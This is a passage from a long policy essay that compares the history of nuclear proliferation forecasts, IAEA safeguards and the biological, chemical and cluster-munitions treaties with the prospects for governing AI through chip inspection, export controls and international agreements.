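Yusuf attributes the early exaggeration partly to analysts who treated technology as the cause of spread and paid too little attention to what governments wanted. The National Planning Association based its list of twelve countries mainly on measures of technical and industrial capacity. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. But Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, who surveyed the candidates in 1962, judged that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957, and it had not built one.

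McNamara's memorandum to Kennedy also assessed how motivated eight candidate countries were to build nuclear weapons, rating China's motivation high, Israel's moderate to high, West Germany's moderate, and the rest low or unclear. China and Israel were the only two of the eight that had the bomb within the ten years his forecast covered. Kennedy's public warning a month later left out this ranking, which was the most accurate part of the forecast.

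Intentions are much harder to observe than reactors, however. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, which compares American, British and West German intelligence on India and Argentina, finds that more information about intentions did not in itself make assessments more accurate. In 1969 British intelligence thought India unlikely to start a weapons programme within five years unless it had reason to expect large-scale Chinese hostilities, and promised policymakers six months' warning of an atmospheric test. India exploded a device underground less than five years later, and British intelligence had not given the warning. The study also finds that the agencies didn't habitually exaggerate the danger unless they expected an arms race.

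The motives for acquiring AI differ greatly from those for acquiring nuclear weapons. Sweden could do without a bomb, but nearly every large company and government has an ordinary commercial or administrative reason to want capable AI. A forecaster who lowers an estimate of AI's spread because nuclear weapons spread less than predicted is assuming a similar reluctance to acquire AI. That assumption may be reasonable for a narrow and frightening use, such as designing a pathogen, but it is a poor one for general-purpose models.

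### One shared picture of history

In *The Oracles of Proliferation*, Pelopidas (2011) attributes the overprediction to a shared assumption that the number of nuclear states rises over time and that policy can only slow the rise. American experts who otherwise disagree have held this view of history since the 1960s. He thinks the word "proliferation" encouraged it. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter borrowed the word in 1961 from biology, where it describes cells multiplying by division, and it suggests that bombs produce more bombs without anyone deciding to build them.

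The facts Pelopidas gathers don't fit that picture well. By the most pessimistic count, 39 states had ever engaged in nuclear activities, whether or not they had decided to build a bomb. Ten acquired nuclear weapons and 28 gave up. Egypt abandoned its nuclear ambitions around the beginning of the 1970s, even though Israel's programme had become better known and Egypt had lost a war to Israel in 1967. If nuclear weapons spread by chain reaction, Egypt should have been among the next to build them. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) describes experts still warning that Iranian and North Korean bombs would lead more states to build their own. Neither Japan nor South Korea built a bomb in the decade after North Korea's first test.

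Pelopidas also argues that experts resisted evidence against the trend. When South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its bombs, American intelligence agencies remained suspicious long after international inspections had ended. Ten experts who share one picture of history provide much less evidence than ten who reached their views separately, which is a serious problem for anyone who combines expert forecasts.

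Miller's results are hard to reconcile with his account. If the shared picture had controlled what analysts could see, their predictions shouldn't have improved so much between 1957 and 1960. Perhaps the picture distorted sweeping predictions about the world more than judgements about one country, where an analyst has to ask what that particular government wants. Beaton's change of mind is consistent with this. In 1962 he and Maddox assessed the candidates country by country and predicted that states able to build a bomb would continue to abstain. Four years later, after the Chinese test, he produced his projection of 32.

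### The warning that helped make itself wrong

Kennedy's number can also be defended as a warning of what might happen if efforts to stop the spread failed. Governments then made those efforts, agreeing the partial test ban within months and the NPT in 1968. Such a forecast is self-defeating because people who believe it act to prevent the outcome. American analysts partly anticipated this effect in their 1960 estimate, where they suggested that the spread of nuclear weapons might increase pressure for a test ban and disarmament.

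Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 more states will build bombs if nobody acts, but only 5 will if the great powers act. Let *p* be the chance that the great powers act.

Expected new nuclear states = *p* × 5 + (1 − *p*) × 20

If *p* is 30 percent, the expected number is 15.5. If an alarming speech raises *p* to 80 percent, the expected number falls to 8. The speaker who warned of 20 may have been right about a world without a treaty, but a reader who took 20 as the likely outcome would have been badly wrong.

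Alarm probably caused some of the shortfall. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* identifies fear of an Indian bomb as a primary American motive for creating the NPT, which is documented evidence of a link between forecast and treaty. But India never joined the treaty and built the bomb, and Canada had already declined to build one before the alarm of the 1960s. From 1960, eight years before there was a treaty to sign, American analysts were mostly right about which countries would not build the bomb, although their ten-year forecasts extended into the treaty's first years.

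The defence is also too convenient, because it can excuse any alarming forecast that fails. To prevent this, a forecaster should publish two estimates in advance, one for what happens if people act on the warning and one for what happens if they ignore it. For AI, the usefulness of a warning also depends on whether anyone can still act on it. Kennedy was talking about decisions that governments had not yet made, whereas a warning that a model's weights will spread is nearly useless once the developer has released them.

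### Why so few countries built the bomb

If the NPT was the main reason nuclear weapons didn't spread further, dangerous AI capabilities should spread until governments agree on limits, then spread more slowly, even to countries that could afford them. But the states most ready to sign the NPT were those that didn't want a bomb, so the fact that they didn't build one doesn't prove that the treaty stopped them. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea joined and later left. Miller's appendix suggests that even contemporary analysts overrated treaties. In 1960 and 1961 they gave too much weight to West Germany's treaty obligations and didn't mention American opposition to a German bomb.

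Alliances are the usual alternative explanation. The 1960 estimate predicted that European governments able to build bombs would hold off as long as they trusted American protection. The equivalent prediction for AI is that allied countries won't build their own leading models as long as they trust Washington to share American ones, but will start national projects when that trust falls. As counterexamples, Pelopidas notes that Britain and France built bombs under an American guarantee, while Libya and South Africa gave up their programmes without one.

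McNamara's explanation was cost. He expected the price of a bomb to fall by a factor of two to five and thought many more countries might then build one. Yet Pelopidas finds that as the technology spread, weapons projects failed more often and the successful ones took longer. Poor countries such as China, Pakistan and North Korea still succeeded, so cost alone can't explain which countries didn't build a bomb. If cost still mattered most, AI will spread as chips and training get cheaper, probably quickly, since developers already release open-weight models that trail the best ones. A treaty would then make little difference unless it also made chips harder to get.

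The world may simply have been lucky. Beaton and Maddox found Swedish and Swiss policy "in dispute" in 1962, and different leaders in a few countries might have led to fifteen nuclear states. In that case, the record is little evidence about AI, and a forecaster should widen the range of possible outcomes without making the central estimate more optimistic.

These accounts can all be partly true, and the coming years may help show how much each one explains. In *Toward a More Proliferated World*, Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues (2020) credit the small number of nuclear states, nine when they wrote, to treaties, American security commitments and tough penalties for states caught seeking weapons. They argue that all of these are weakening, and list seven trends likely to shape the next ten to twenty years. The trends include allies losing confidence in American protection, sanctions losing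 force, and China and Russia selling nuclear technology with fewer conditions attached.

All seven trends point towards more proliferation, which should make readers who know the history a little wary. But Brewer and colleagues avoid two errors of the 1960s by declining to predict how many states will have nuclear weapons and by examining the motives of particular governments, those of South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. If South Korea built a bomb because it no longer trusted Washington, while countries with less to fear kept to the same treaty, the alliance explanation would gain considerable support. Forecasters could then take more seriously the idea that access to American AI will decide which allies build their own.

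### Would spies keep AI rivals close behind?

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) covers how quickly the first country followed the United States, rather than how many countries followed, which the counts above concern. Soviet spies obtained thousands of pages of British and American material. In March 1943 they reported that reactors would make plutonium, which could fuel a bomb, and in October 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs supplied a very detailed description of the implosion bomb, the type dropped on Nagasaki. Ord cites the common estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years. On that estimate, the first Soviet test would have come in 1950 or 1951 without spying, which is within the range American intelligence gave in 1946 but well before the date it later thought most likely.

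Ord uses this record to argue that leaks will keep rival AI developers close behind. He estimates from it that key ideas would leak roughly two months to two years after a breakthrough.

The weak step in the argument is assuming that leaked ideas produce close rivals. The Soviets had Fuchs's description of the bomb in October 1945 and still needed almost four years to test one, partly because they were short of uranium. An AI developer with stolen methods but too few chips could also fall years behind, though one that stole finished weights wouldn't have to repeat the training. Ord's range describes only the leaking of ideas, and how far behind a rival falls also depends on what else it needs.

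Rivals can also keep up without spies. After the discovery of fission became public in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each worked out the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. The bombing of Hiroshima proved to every government that a bomb was feasible, and Moscow expanded its programme immediately. The Soviets also learned from American efforts at secrecy. In 1940 they noticed that prominent physicists had stopped publishing and realised that the Americans must be working on a bomb. After the war they compared two editions of an official American report sentence by sentence, and a deleted line alerted them to an important problem in running reactors.

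Ord acknowledges that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, and that it could draw on communist sympathisers abroad. He guesses that spying will remain effective anyway, and suggests that a belief in open technology could motivate leakers as communism once did. *Lock Down the Labs*, from Situational Awareness, also treats espionage as a serious threat but is more hopeful about defence. It argues that the United States will lose its lead in AI unless its laboratories take security seriously very soon. Since Ord's estimate already allows for wartime security, the disagreement is largely over whether an AI company can keep secrets better than the Manhattan Project did.

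A small gap between AI developers wouldn't settle whether leaks help rivals keep up, because published research and independent discovery could produce the same gap. A more informative test would be whether a leading laboratory's lead grows after it sharply tightens its security. If the lead grows, the laboratory's rivals were probably benefiting from leaks that better security can stop. If the lead stays the same, either secrets are still getting out or the rivals never needed them.

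## Nuclear inspection and the control of AI chips

A shortage of uranium delayed the Soviet bomb even after spies had delivered the design. Getting weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is still the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon, so international inspectors concentrate on tracking those materials. People who want an international agency for AI usually propose that it track chips. They expect that states could govern advanced AI by controlling its scarcest physical input, as states have tried to do with nuclear weapons.

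### How safeguards work

The NPT obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. As Baker describes the basic agreement, the state declares every facility that holds such material, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites, and makes the operators keep accounts of what arrives, stays and leaves. Inspectors then check the accounts against the material. Much of this work is simple, such as counting items and weighing containers, but inspectors also use radiation detectors and send samples to laboratories. Between visits, they use cameras and tamper-evident seals to confirm that nobody has touched a stored container and that the last count is still valid.

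The International Atomic Energy Agency tries to detect any diversion of roughly enough material for one bomb, which it puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics think a bomb might need only a half to an eighth as much. To catch a diversion in time, inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon.

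They can't measure every container precisely, so they take random samples. Suppose a state has removed a little material from a tenth of the containers in a large store, and that a precise measurement always reveals the loss. The chance that a sample of *n* containers exposes the theft is

P(detection) = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

A sample of 22 gives a 90 percent chance of finding a tampered container, and a sample of 29 gives 95 percent. The agency aims for this range with the most sensitive material. The sample needed hardly depends on the size of the store, so the same method could work for a data centre with 100,000 chips. Inspectors need a larger sample when the cheating is concentrated in fewer containers. If the state has tampered with only one in a hundred, they need to measure 230 for a 90 percent chance of finding one.

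When the accounts and the material don't match, the agency asks for an explanation, repeats its measurements or requests a special inspection. If it still can't confirm that the state is complying, it can report the state to the UN Security Council. It doesn't have to prove that anyone is building a bomb, but it seems to refer states only when there is fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. Governments then decide what to do, and the NPT specifies no penalties.

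### The sites that inspectors missed

Safeguards have worked well at the sites inspectors know about. In about fifty years of comprehensive safeguards agreements, Baker found no attempt to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility they covered. But by the early 1990s Iraq had come close to building a bomb in secret facilities while inspectors were visiting its declared ones. The agency had very little authority to look for undeclared sites. According to some experts, the diplomats who negotiated the agreements had assumed that national intelligence agencies would find and report any secret plants. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities that these safeguards missed.

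After Iraq, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit almost any location at short notice and swab surfaces for particles of nuclear material. In Iran, these swabs revealed uranium particles at three suspected sites. But the protocol's record is short. Baker wrote in 2023 that Iran was the only known case of a state pursuing nuclear weapons while under the protocol, and that inspectors still depended on intelligence agencies for most of their leads.

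Iran also shows that inspectors can confirm violations and refer them to the Security Council but cannot make governments keep the deal that follows. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) recounts that whistleblowers exposed the Iranian programme, inspectors confirmed the violations, and the IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council. Sanctions followed, then a deal under which Iran cut back its programme and accepted extensive inspections. The deal took effect in 2016, but the United States withdrew in 2018. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. By the summer of 2026, according to Daalder's *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, the United States was fighting a war explicitly to keep Iran from building a bomb.

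If AI inspection follows the IAEA's history, the first system would probably cover declared data centres and miss hidden ones, and governments would strengthen it only after catching a violator. Baker finds that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced a weaker one. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for long-range missiles, which mattered more.

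### Uranium and chips

Like uranium, advanced chips are physical, countable and hard to make. Girish Sastry and his co-authors based their 2024 case for governing compute on these properties. They argued that large collections of chips are detectable, that suppliers can withhold chips from particular buyers, and that regulators can measure how much computing a given number of chips can do. The supply chain is also very concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines made only by the Dutch company ASML.

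Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they emit radiation and leave particles behind for inspectors to find. Chips emit no radiation, and a hall that once held thousands of them keeps no comparable trace after the owner moves them. Inspectors would have to rely more on sales records, serial numbers, electricity use and informers.

Unlike uranium, chips could keep a record of their own use. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes hardware that would use cryptography to attest to its past activity without disclosing the details of a secret training process. If engineers can make such hardware hard to tamper with, inspectors could learn more about past activity from it than from a radiation detector.

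There is also no chip equivalent of the IAEA's 8 kilograms. Critics dispute that figure, but the physics behind it doesn't change from year to year. The number of chips that a dangerous model requires falls as developers find better algorithms. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that efficiency doubles every year. After *t* years a training run that now needs 100,000 chips would need

chips required = 100,000 ÷ 2ᵗ

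If the prohibited work needs 100,000 chips at first but only 12,500 after three years, a rule that covers only sites with 100,000 chips would miss data centres able to do it. Lowering the threshold to match would bring more and more ordinary businesses under the rule. Sastry et al. list this problem among the limits of their own approach, along with the danger from specialised models that never needed many chips.

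The analogy between nuclear inspection and chip control is weakest once training is over. In September 2026 the nuclear scholars Christopher LaRoche and Ankit Panda published a critique of the analogy in *Foreign Affairs*. Digi24's summary, *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, contrasts bomb material, which inspectors can account for, with AI models, which people can copy, transfer and adapt. Recovering stolen plutonium deprives the thief of it, but seizing the chips after an illegal training run achieves much less if someone has already copied the weights. A chip agency would therefore need to detect violations during training, and forecasts of its success should consider its speed as well as its accuracy.

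### Enrichment plants and data centres

An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if the operator rearranges them. Similarly, a data centre that answers customers' questions can also train a new model. In both cases, the equipment alone doesn't show what its owner is doing. Large data centres may be harder to hide than centrifuge plants, which can be small, use little power and sit underground, as Iran's did at Fordow. Daley points out that data centres and their power sources are visible from outside, and that an agreement could require their operators to hand over logs.

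An inspector at an enrichment plant can take a sample and have a laboratory measure how enriched the uranium is, but no comparable test shows what an ordinary chip calculated last week. An operator can also switch chips from serving customers to training by changing the software, so a visit every three months would reveal little unless the chips or the building kept continuous records. The work may also be spread across several sites, and Daley notes that a real agreement would need help from the other countries that host chips, cloud services and parts of distributed training runs.

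To see what inspection would involve, he imagines a deal in which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a certain size. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare the records with inventories of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. Unlike the NPT, the deal would also specify what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one.

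His main worry is that the records that would reassure Washington about a Chinese laboratory would also reveal Chinese secrets. Limiting the records protects the secrets but leaves Washington with more doubt. Better AI doesn't solve this, because analysts who use it to find violations can also use it to extract more secrets from the same data.

Nuclear inspectors have found partial ways to protect the host's secrets. Hosts escort them and check their equipment, and under some missile treaties the host could cover its warheads during an inspection. The IAEA has reported that it knows of no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970. This is the agency's own account, however, and most of the information concerned civilian nuclear plants. The companies training the best AI models, by contrast, would be opening their most valuable asset to a rival power.

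Daley's example of how such disputes end is the disagreement over inspections that helped keep underground tests out of the 1963 test ban. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government would tolerate, not results from seismology. A forecaster who studies only the progress of chip-monitoring technology leaves out this kind of political judgement.

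### The IAEA and an AI agency

Like Altman, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has cited the IAEA as an example for AI. Proposals differ, but Wasil says they generally describe a body that would set safety standards, check that developers follow them, and spread the benefits of AI around the world. Some proposals would have the body monitor chips as the IAEA monitors uranium.

Much of the IAEA's ordinary work would carry over to AI. A standing staff of technical experts can investigate a suspicion and publish a finding that other countries believe. This is hard for a national intelligence agency, because its methods are secret and it has an obvious interest in the answer. The IAEA also coordinates information and help during nuclear emergencies. Verification is not very expensive. The IAEA had about $150 million for it in 2022, and Baker's rough calculations suggest that the direct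 cost of inspecting large data centres would be about the same or less.

AI inspections would cover different countries, however. The IAEA mainly checks states that have promised not to build a bomb, while the five recognised nuclear powers have only volunteered some of their civilian plants for inspection. With AI, American and Chinese compliance would matter most. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon complain that AI thinkers often conflate two kinds of verification. The IAEA looks inside a state to confirm that its nuclear programme is civilian, whereas in arms control rival states check that each is keeping to negotiated limits. A cap on American and Chinese training runs would be arms control, and its closest precedents are the missile treaties under which the two Cold War superpowers inspected each other.

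The IAEA's last resort wouldn't work against either country, since both can veto action in the Security Council. Russia used its position there to block stricter measures against its ally Syria over chemical weapons. The usual remedy in a two-party treaty is to leave. The United States left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons after accusing Russia of testing a prohibited missile. The threat of withdrawal might deter some cheating, but a country far ahead in AI might not mind if the treaty ended.

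Another difference is that governments built the bomb, while private companies lead in AI. The *Foreign Affairs* essay, in the Russian text published by Minval, says commercial pressure is pushing these companies to move faster than states can regulate them. Private ownership doesn't rule out safeguards, because governments already require the operators of nuclear plants by law to keep accounts for the IAEA. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. If they are right, the best early sign of an effective AI agency will be national laws that make companies report their chips and training runs, because without those laws the agency would have no accounts to check.

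Members also have to get something in return. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal of 1953 offered countries nuclear technology if they gave up using it for weapons. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar bargain for AI, in which only states with adequate domestic regulation could have powerful chips. That could work as long as countries want the chips badly and can't get them elsewhere. Writing in AI Frontiers, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn doubt that either condition will hold. They expect Chinese companies to eventually make comparable chips. They also argue that if open models only slightly behind the best are good enough for most business and military uses, states will have less reason to stockpile controlled chips.

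### Why the forecasts differ

Baker and his critics agree on many of the facts. Baker's optimism depends on engineers and governments preparing for chip inspections in time. Panda and McKeon also value the technical work, but they think domestic and international politics has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification and will probably be the main one for AI. Both views could be right, in which case good inspection methods could exist for years before anyone agrees to use them.

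Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear model for AI. They argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and that even an old, crude bomb transforms its position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. A non-proliferation system for AI would therefore have no single threshold to enforce. They expect export controls to delay a country's competitors, and they recommend governing particular uses of AI through standards and existing institutions.

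Because the value of AI chips increases gradually with their number, an inspector's job should also be easier, which Horowitz and Kahn don't consider. The IAEA has to guard against the diversion of even one bomb's worth of plutonium. If a country hid two percent of its AI chips and gained only a small advantage from them, a much cruder inspection system would be good enough. But governments would feel less urgency about setting one up.

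Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might change this by giving whoever built it first a lasting advantage. AI would then be more like the bomb, and small violations could be decisive. But Daley points out that a country expecting such an advantage has no incentive to accept monitoring that would warn its rival. The leader is therefore least likely to agree to strict inspection when it is most needed. His own scheme assumes that both governments expect any lead to be temporary. Starting from AI's potential to amplify a state's power, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States shouldn't want such agreements at all.

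The *Foreign Affairs* essay adds a reason for caution about the nuclear record itself. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, and Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian ones. Baker's evidence shows how well inspectors can detect violations, but it can't show how many states would have stopped without pressure from a superpower. The United States could threaten to withdraw military support from Taiwan, but it has no such leverage over China.

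### What export controls have shown since 2022

Nobody has tried safeguards on AI chips, but the United States has been trying to keep the most advanced ones from China since October 2022. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, soon produced slower versions that stayed within the limits, and a year later the US government banned those as well. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports that smugglers have taken advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale.

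US policy has been just as unsteady. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped chip imports for most countries and allowed more for those that met security conditions, similar to Belfield's arrangement. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. It also stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to satisfy earlier export rules, then allowed sales again three months later. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the considerably more powerful H200 if the US government received a quarter of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its licensing rules to match. By November the US was tightening its controls again, this time on access through overseas data centres.

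In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed, partly to help domestic suppliers. Horowitz and Kahn expect export controls to encourage this substitution of Chinese chips for American ones. A forecaster therefore can't predict China's computing power from American rules alone.

This record is evidence against any forecast that assumes chips are as easy to withhold as plutonium. The policy reversals may be stronger evidence than the smuggling. Better enforcement might reduce smuggling, but controls can't be much firmer than the government's commitment to them. The US government has treated chips partly as a security risk and partly as a valuable export, whereas few governments have been as willing to sell material for nuclear bombs.

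The smuggling record is a much weaker test of Baker's forecast. Officials enforce chip export rules mainly at the point of sale, and often have little idea where the chips are afterwards. Under nuclear safeguards, the owner has to keep accounting for the material, and inspectors come back to check. Chip smuggling has flourished without these requirements, so it doesn't show that they would fail. For a fairer test, a group of countries would have to make chip owners report their inventories regularly and let outsiders check a random sample. If large numbers of chips still disappeared, that would seriously weaken the comparison with uranium.

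## The biological and chemical weapons treaties

Inspectors can keep track of uranium partly because few industries use it. Dangerous chemicals and microbes are much more common, because factories, farms and hospitals need many of them, or close relatives, for ordinary work. Governments have still banned chemical and biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has no inspectors, while the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 has an agency that can send them to any member country. The bans are otherwise very similar, so forecasters compare them to work out what an AI agreement would need and which kind governments are likely to produce.

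### Two similar bans

Both treaties extend the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states make and store them. The treaties also ban developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, and require members to get rid of any they have.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1972 | 1993 |
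| In force | 1975 | 1997 |
| Members in 2024 | 187 | 193 |
| What members report | Laboratories, biodefence programmes and disease outbreaks, once a year; nobody checks the reports | Weapons and relevant chemical plants; inspectors check the declarations |
| Inspections | None | Routine visits, and challenge inspections at short notice |
| Permanent staff | A support unit of three | An agency of several hundred |

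*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the most intrusive power of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the challenge inspection. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for one at about 12 hours' notice, and the accused state can't refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member council vote to stop it.

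In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member asked for a challenge inspection. The OPCW relied mainly on routine inspections, and by July 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects a violation can consult the other members or complain to the UN Security Council.

### Violations under both treaties

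The Soviet Union joined the BWC and secretly violated it on an enormous scale. From 1973, Biopreparat developed and made biological weapons behind a civilian front. According to Wasil and colleagues, it employed more than 50,000 people, stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, but the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

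Governments have broken the CWC too. Syria joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. OPCW investigators documented this, and in 2021 the other members suspended some of Syria's rights. But Russia, Syria's ally, protected it in the Security Council. Syria did not offer the inspectors full cooperation until after rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024.

Russia's record shows the limits of checking declarations. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later someone poisoned a former Russian spy with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, and Britain blamed the Russian state. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Wasil and colleagues report that the OPCW found the evidence it had received "insufficiently substantiated" and did not open an official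 inspection.

Inspectors make violations more likely to come to light, so a forecaster who simply counted known violations might conclude that the treaty with inspectors works worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that five members cheat under each treaty, and that outsiders discover 80 percent of the cheating under the treaty with inspectors and 20 percent under the other. The treaty with inspectors would then have four known violators, and the other would have one.

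Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement will need robust verification, because inspection powers were vital to the OPCW and the lack of them undermined the BWC. The cases support the slightly narrower conclusion that inspections help expose violations. OPCW investigators gave other governments an account of Syria's attacks within a few years, without waiting for a defector, but like the nuclear inspectors in Iran, they couldn't force compliance. An AI agency with similar powers could expose a forbidden training project and still be unable to stop it.

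### Why only one treaty has inspectors

An army needs tonnes of nerve agent to fight with, along with plants to make it and depots to store it. Biological agents multiply, so a government can keep a small culture and grow a stock when it wants one, using the same kind of fermenters as a vaccine maker. An inspector therefore learns much less from a clean fermenter and a freezer of microbes than from a depot full of chemical shells.

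Industry's interests also differed. American chemical companies helped negotiators design inspections they could accept, and they lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty in 1997. They wanted to avoid being associated with poison gas, and they would have lost some exports if the United States had stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members. Drug and biotechnology companies had no comparable exports at risk and worried that inspectors would expose valuable strains and production methods.

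The timing of the two treaties also mattered. In the late 1960s Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately because a ban on them looked easier to get. President Nixon gave up the American ones in 1969, and many officers doubted that such weapons were useful in battle. Western governments accepted a ban without inspections partly because they didn't think they were giving up much, and the Soviet Union wouldn't have accepted inspections anyway. By the time negotiators finished the CWC, the Soviet Union had dropped its objection to inspections on its territory and had since dissolved.

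Members of the BWC later tried to add verification to the treaty. A group of experts began studying possible measures in 1991, and later talks produced a draft protocol with declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in 2001. According to Wasil and colleagues, it objected that the protocol was too weak, since a cheat could hide its work at sites it had no duty to declare, and that inspections would put companies' proprietary information at risk. It is hard to meet both objections at once, and the same would be true for inspections of data centres.

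Governments negotiated the failed protocol in the 1990s, when the great powers were on good terms and the CWC came into force. Those good relations may have been necessary for chemical inspections, but they weren't enough to produce biological ones.

Inspectors can sometimes detect a biological weapons programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors in Iraq discovered that the country had imported tens of tonnes of the medium used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. The size of the imports exposed the programme, as it might expose a chemical one. But the inspectors had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country, and no government has voluntarily accepted anything similar.

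Two treaties can't show how much each of these causes mattered, because nearly all of them favoured inspections for chemical weapons and worked against inspections for biological weapons. A forecaster who thinks quantities were decisive will expect AI inspections to depend on chips, while one who thinks industry was decisive has more reason to watch what AI companies lobby for.

### Which treaty would an AI agreement resemble?

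The most pessimistic forecast comes from *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. They warn that military AI may follow the BWC, with signed treaties but only voluntary reporting and no verification. They see three parallels: developers can build autonomous weapons on civilian hardware, a model made for logistics or surveillance can be repurposed to choose targets, and major powers resist binding rules, as they did in 2001.

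The technical parallels with military software are good. A copy of a model's weights also resembles a culture in a freezer, because it is small, easy to hide and enough to start again from. Training the largest models is closer to chemical production, because it takes a lot of equipment at sites that are hard to conceal. Both histories could therefore apply to AI. Governments might inspect the biggest data centres but not check what software an army has installed in its drones.

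Wan and colleagues also argue that verification needs mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability, and that these conditions ended along with the optimism that followed the Soviet collapse. The history of the biological protocol suggests that these conditions may not be enough. If they returned, AI negotiators would still have to reconcile inspection with secrecy.

Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept more intrusive checks when they see more danger. This fits the CWC reasonably well, since chemical weapons had killed soldiers in the First World War and Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s. It doesn't explain why the BWC has no formal verification system, because biological weapons could be at least as deadly. Perhaps governments respond more to harm they have already seen than to harm they can predict. If so, an AI agreement signed before any disaster is likely to have weak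 checks, even if its signatories say the risk is extreme.

Another of their lessons is that benefits attract members, such as the OPCW's support for peaceful chemistry. The BWC is a reason to be careful with this lesson, because it has nearly as many members as the CWC but offers them much less. This is probably because states risk so little by joining when nobody checks compliance. If an early AI treaty had 180 members, a forecaster could infer very little from that number about whether they were complying.

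### The cluster munitions treaty

Wan and colleagues see a way to get binding rules on military AI without waiting for the major powers. Their model is the treaty on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Some bomblets don't explode when they land, but kill people years later. Governments had discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any member can block a new rule.

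In 2007 a group of frustrated states began separate talks, known as the Oslo Process. They agreed on the goal before negotiating and gave themselves two years. They allowed votes, so no state had a veto, and they included campaign groups in the talks. Governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008.

Wan and colleagues say 111 states signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions. That matches the number of full members in Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), which lists another 12 states that had signed but not ratified. Vanuatu has since joined, making 112 members. The United States, Russia and China have never signed.

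The members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions have mostly done what they promised. Mines Action Canada (2026), a campaign group, reports no confirmed use, production or transfer by any state after it joined. Forty-two members have destroyed their declared stocks, which held 179 million bomblets. Some would have scrapped ageing weapons anyway, but these bomblets can no longer be used or sold.

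The treaty did much less to restrain non-members. Ten countries used cluster munitions in its first 15 years, none of them members, according to Global Issues' *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running* (2025). Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that the United States announced at least seven transfers of the weapons to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. Mines Action Canada counts at least 1,063 people killed or injured by the weapons in 2025, a total that few other years have exceeded since campaigners began counting.

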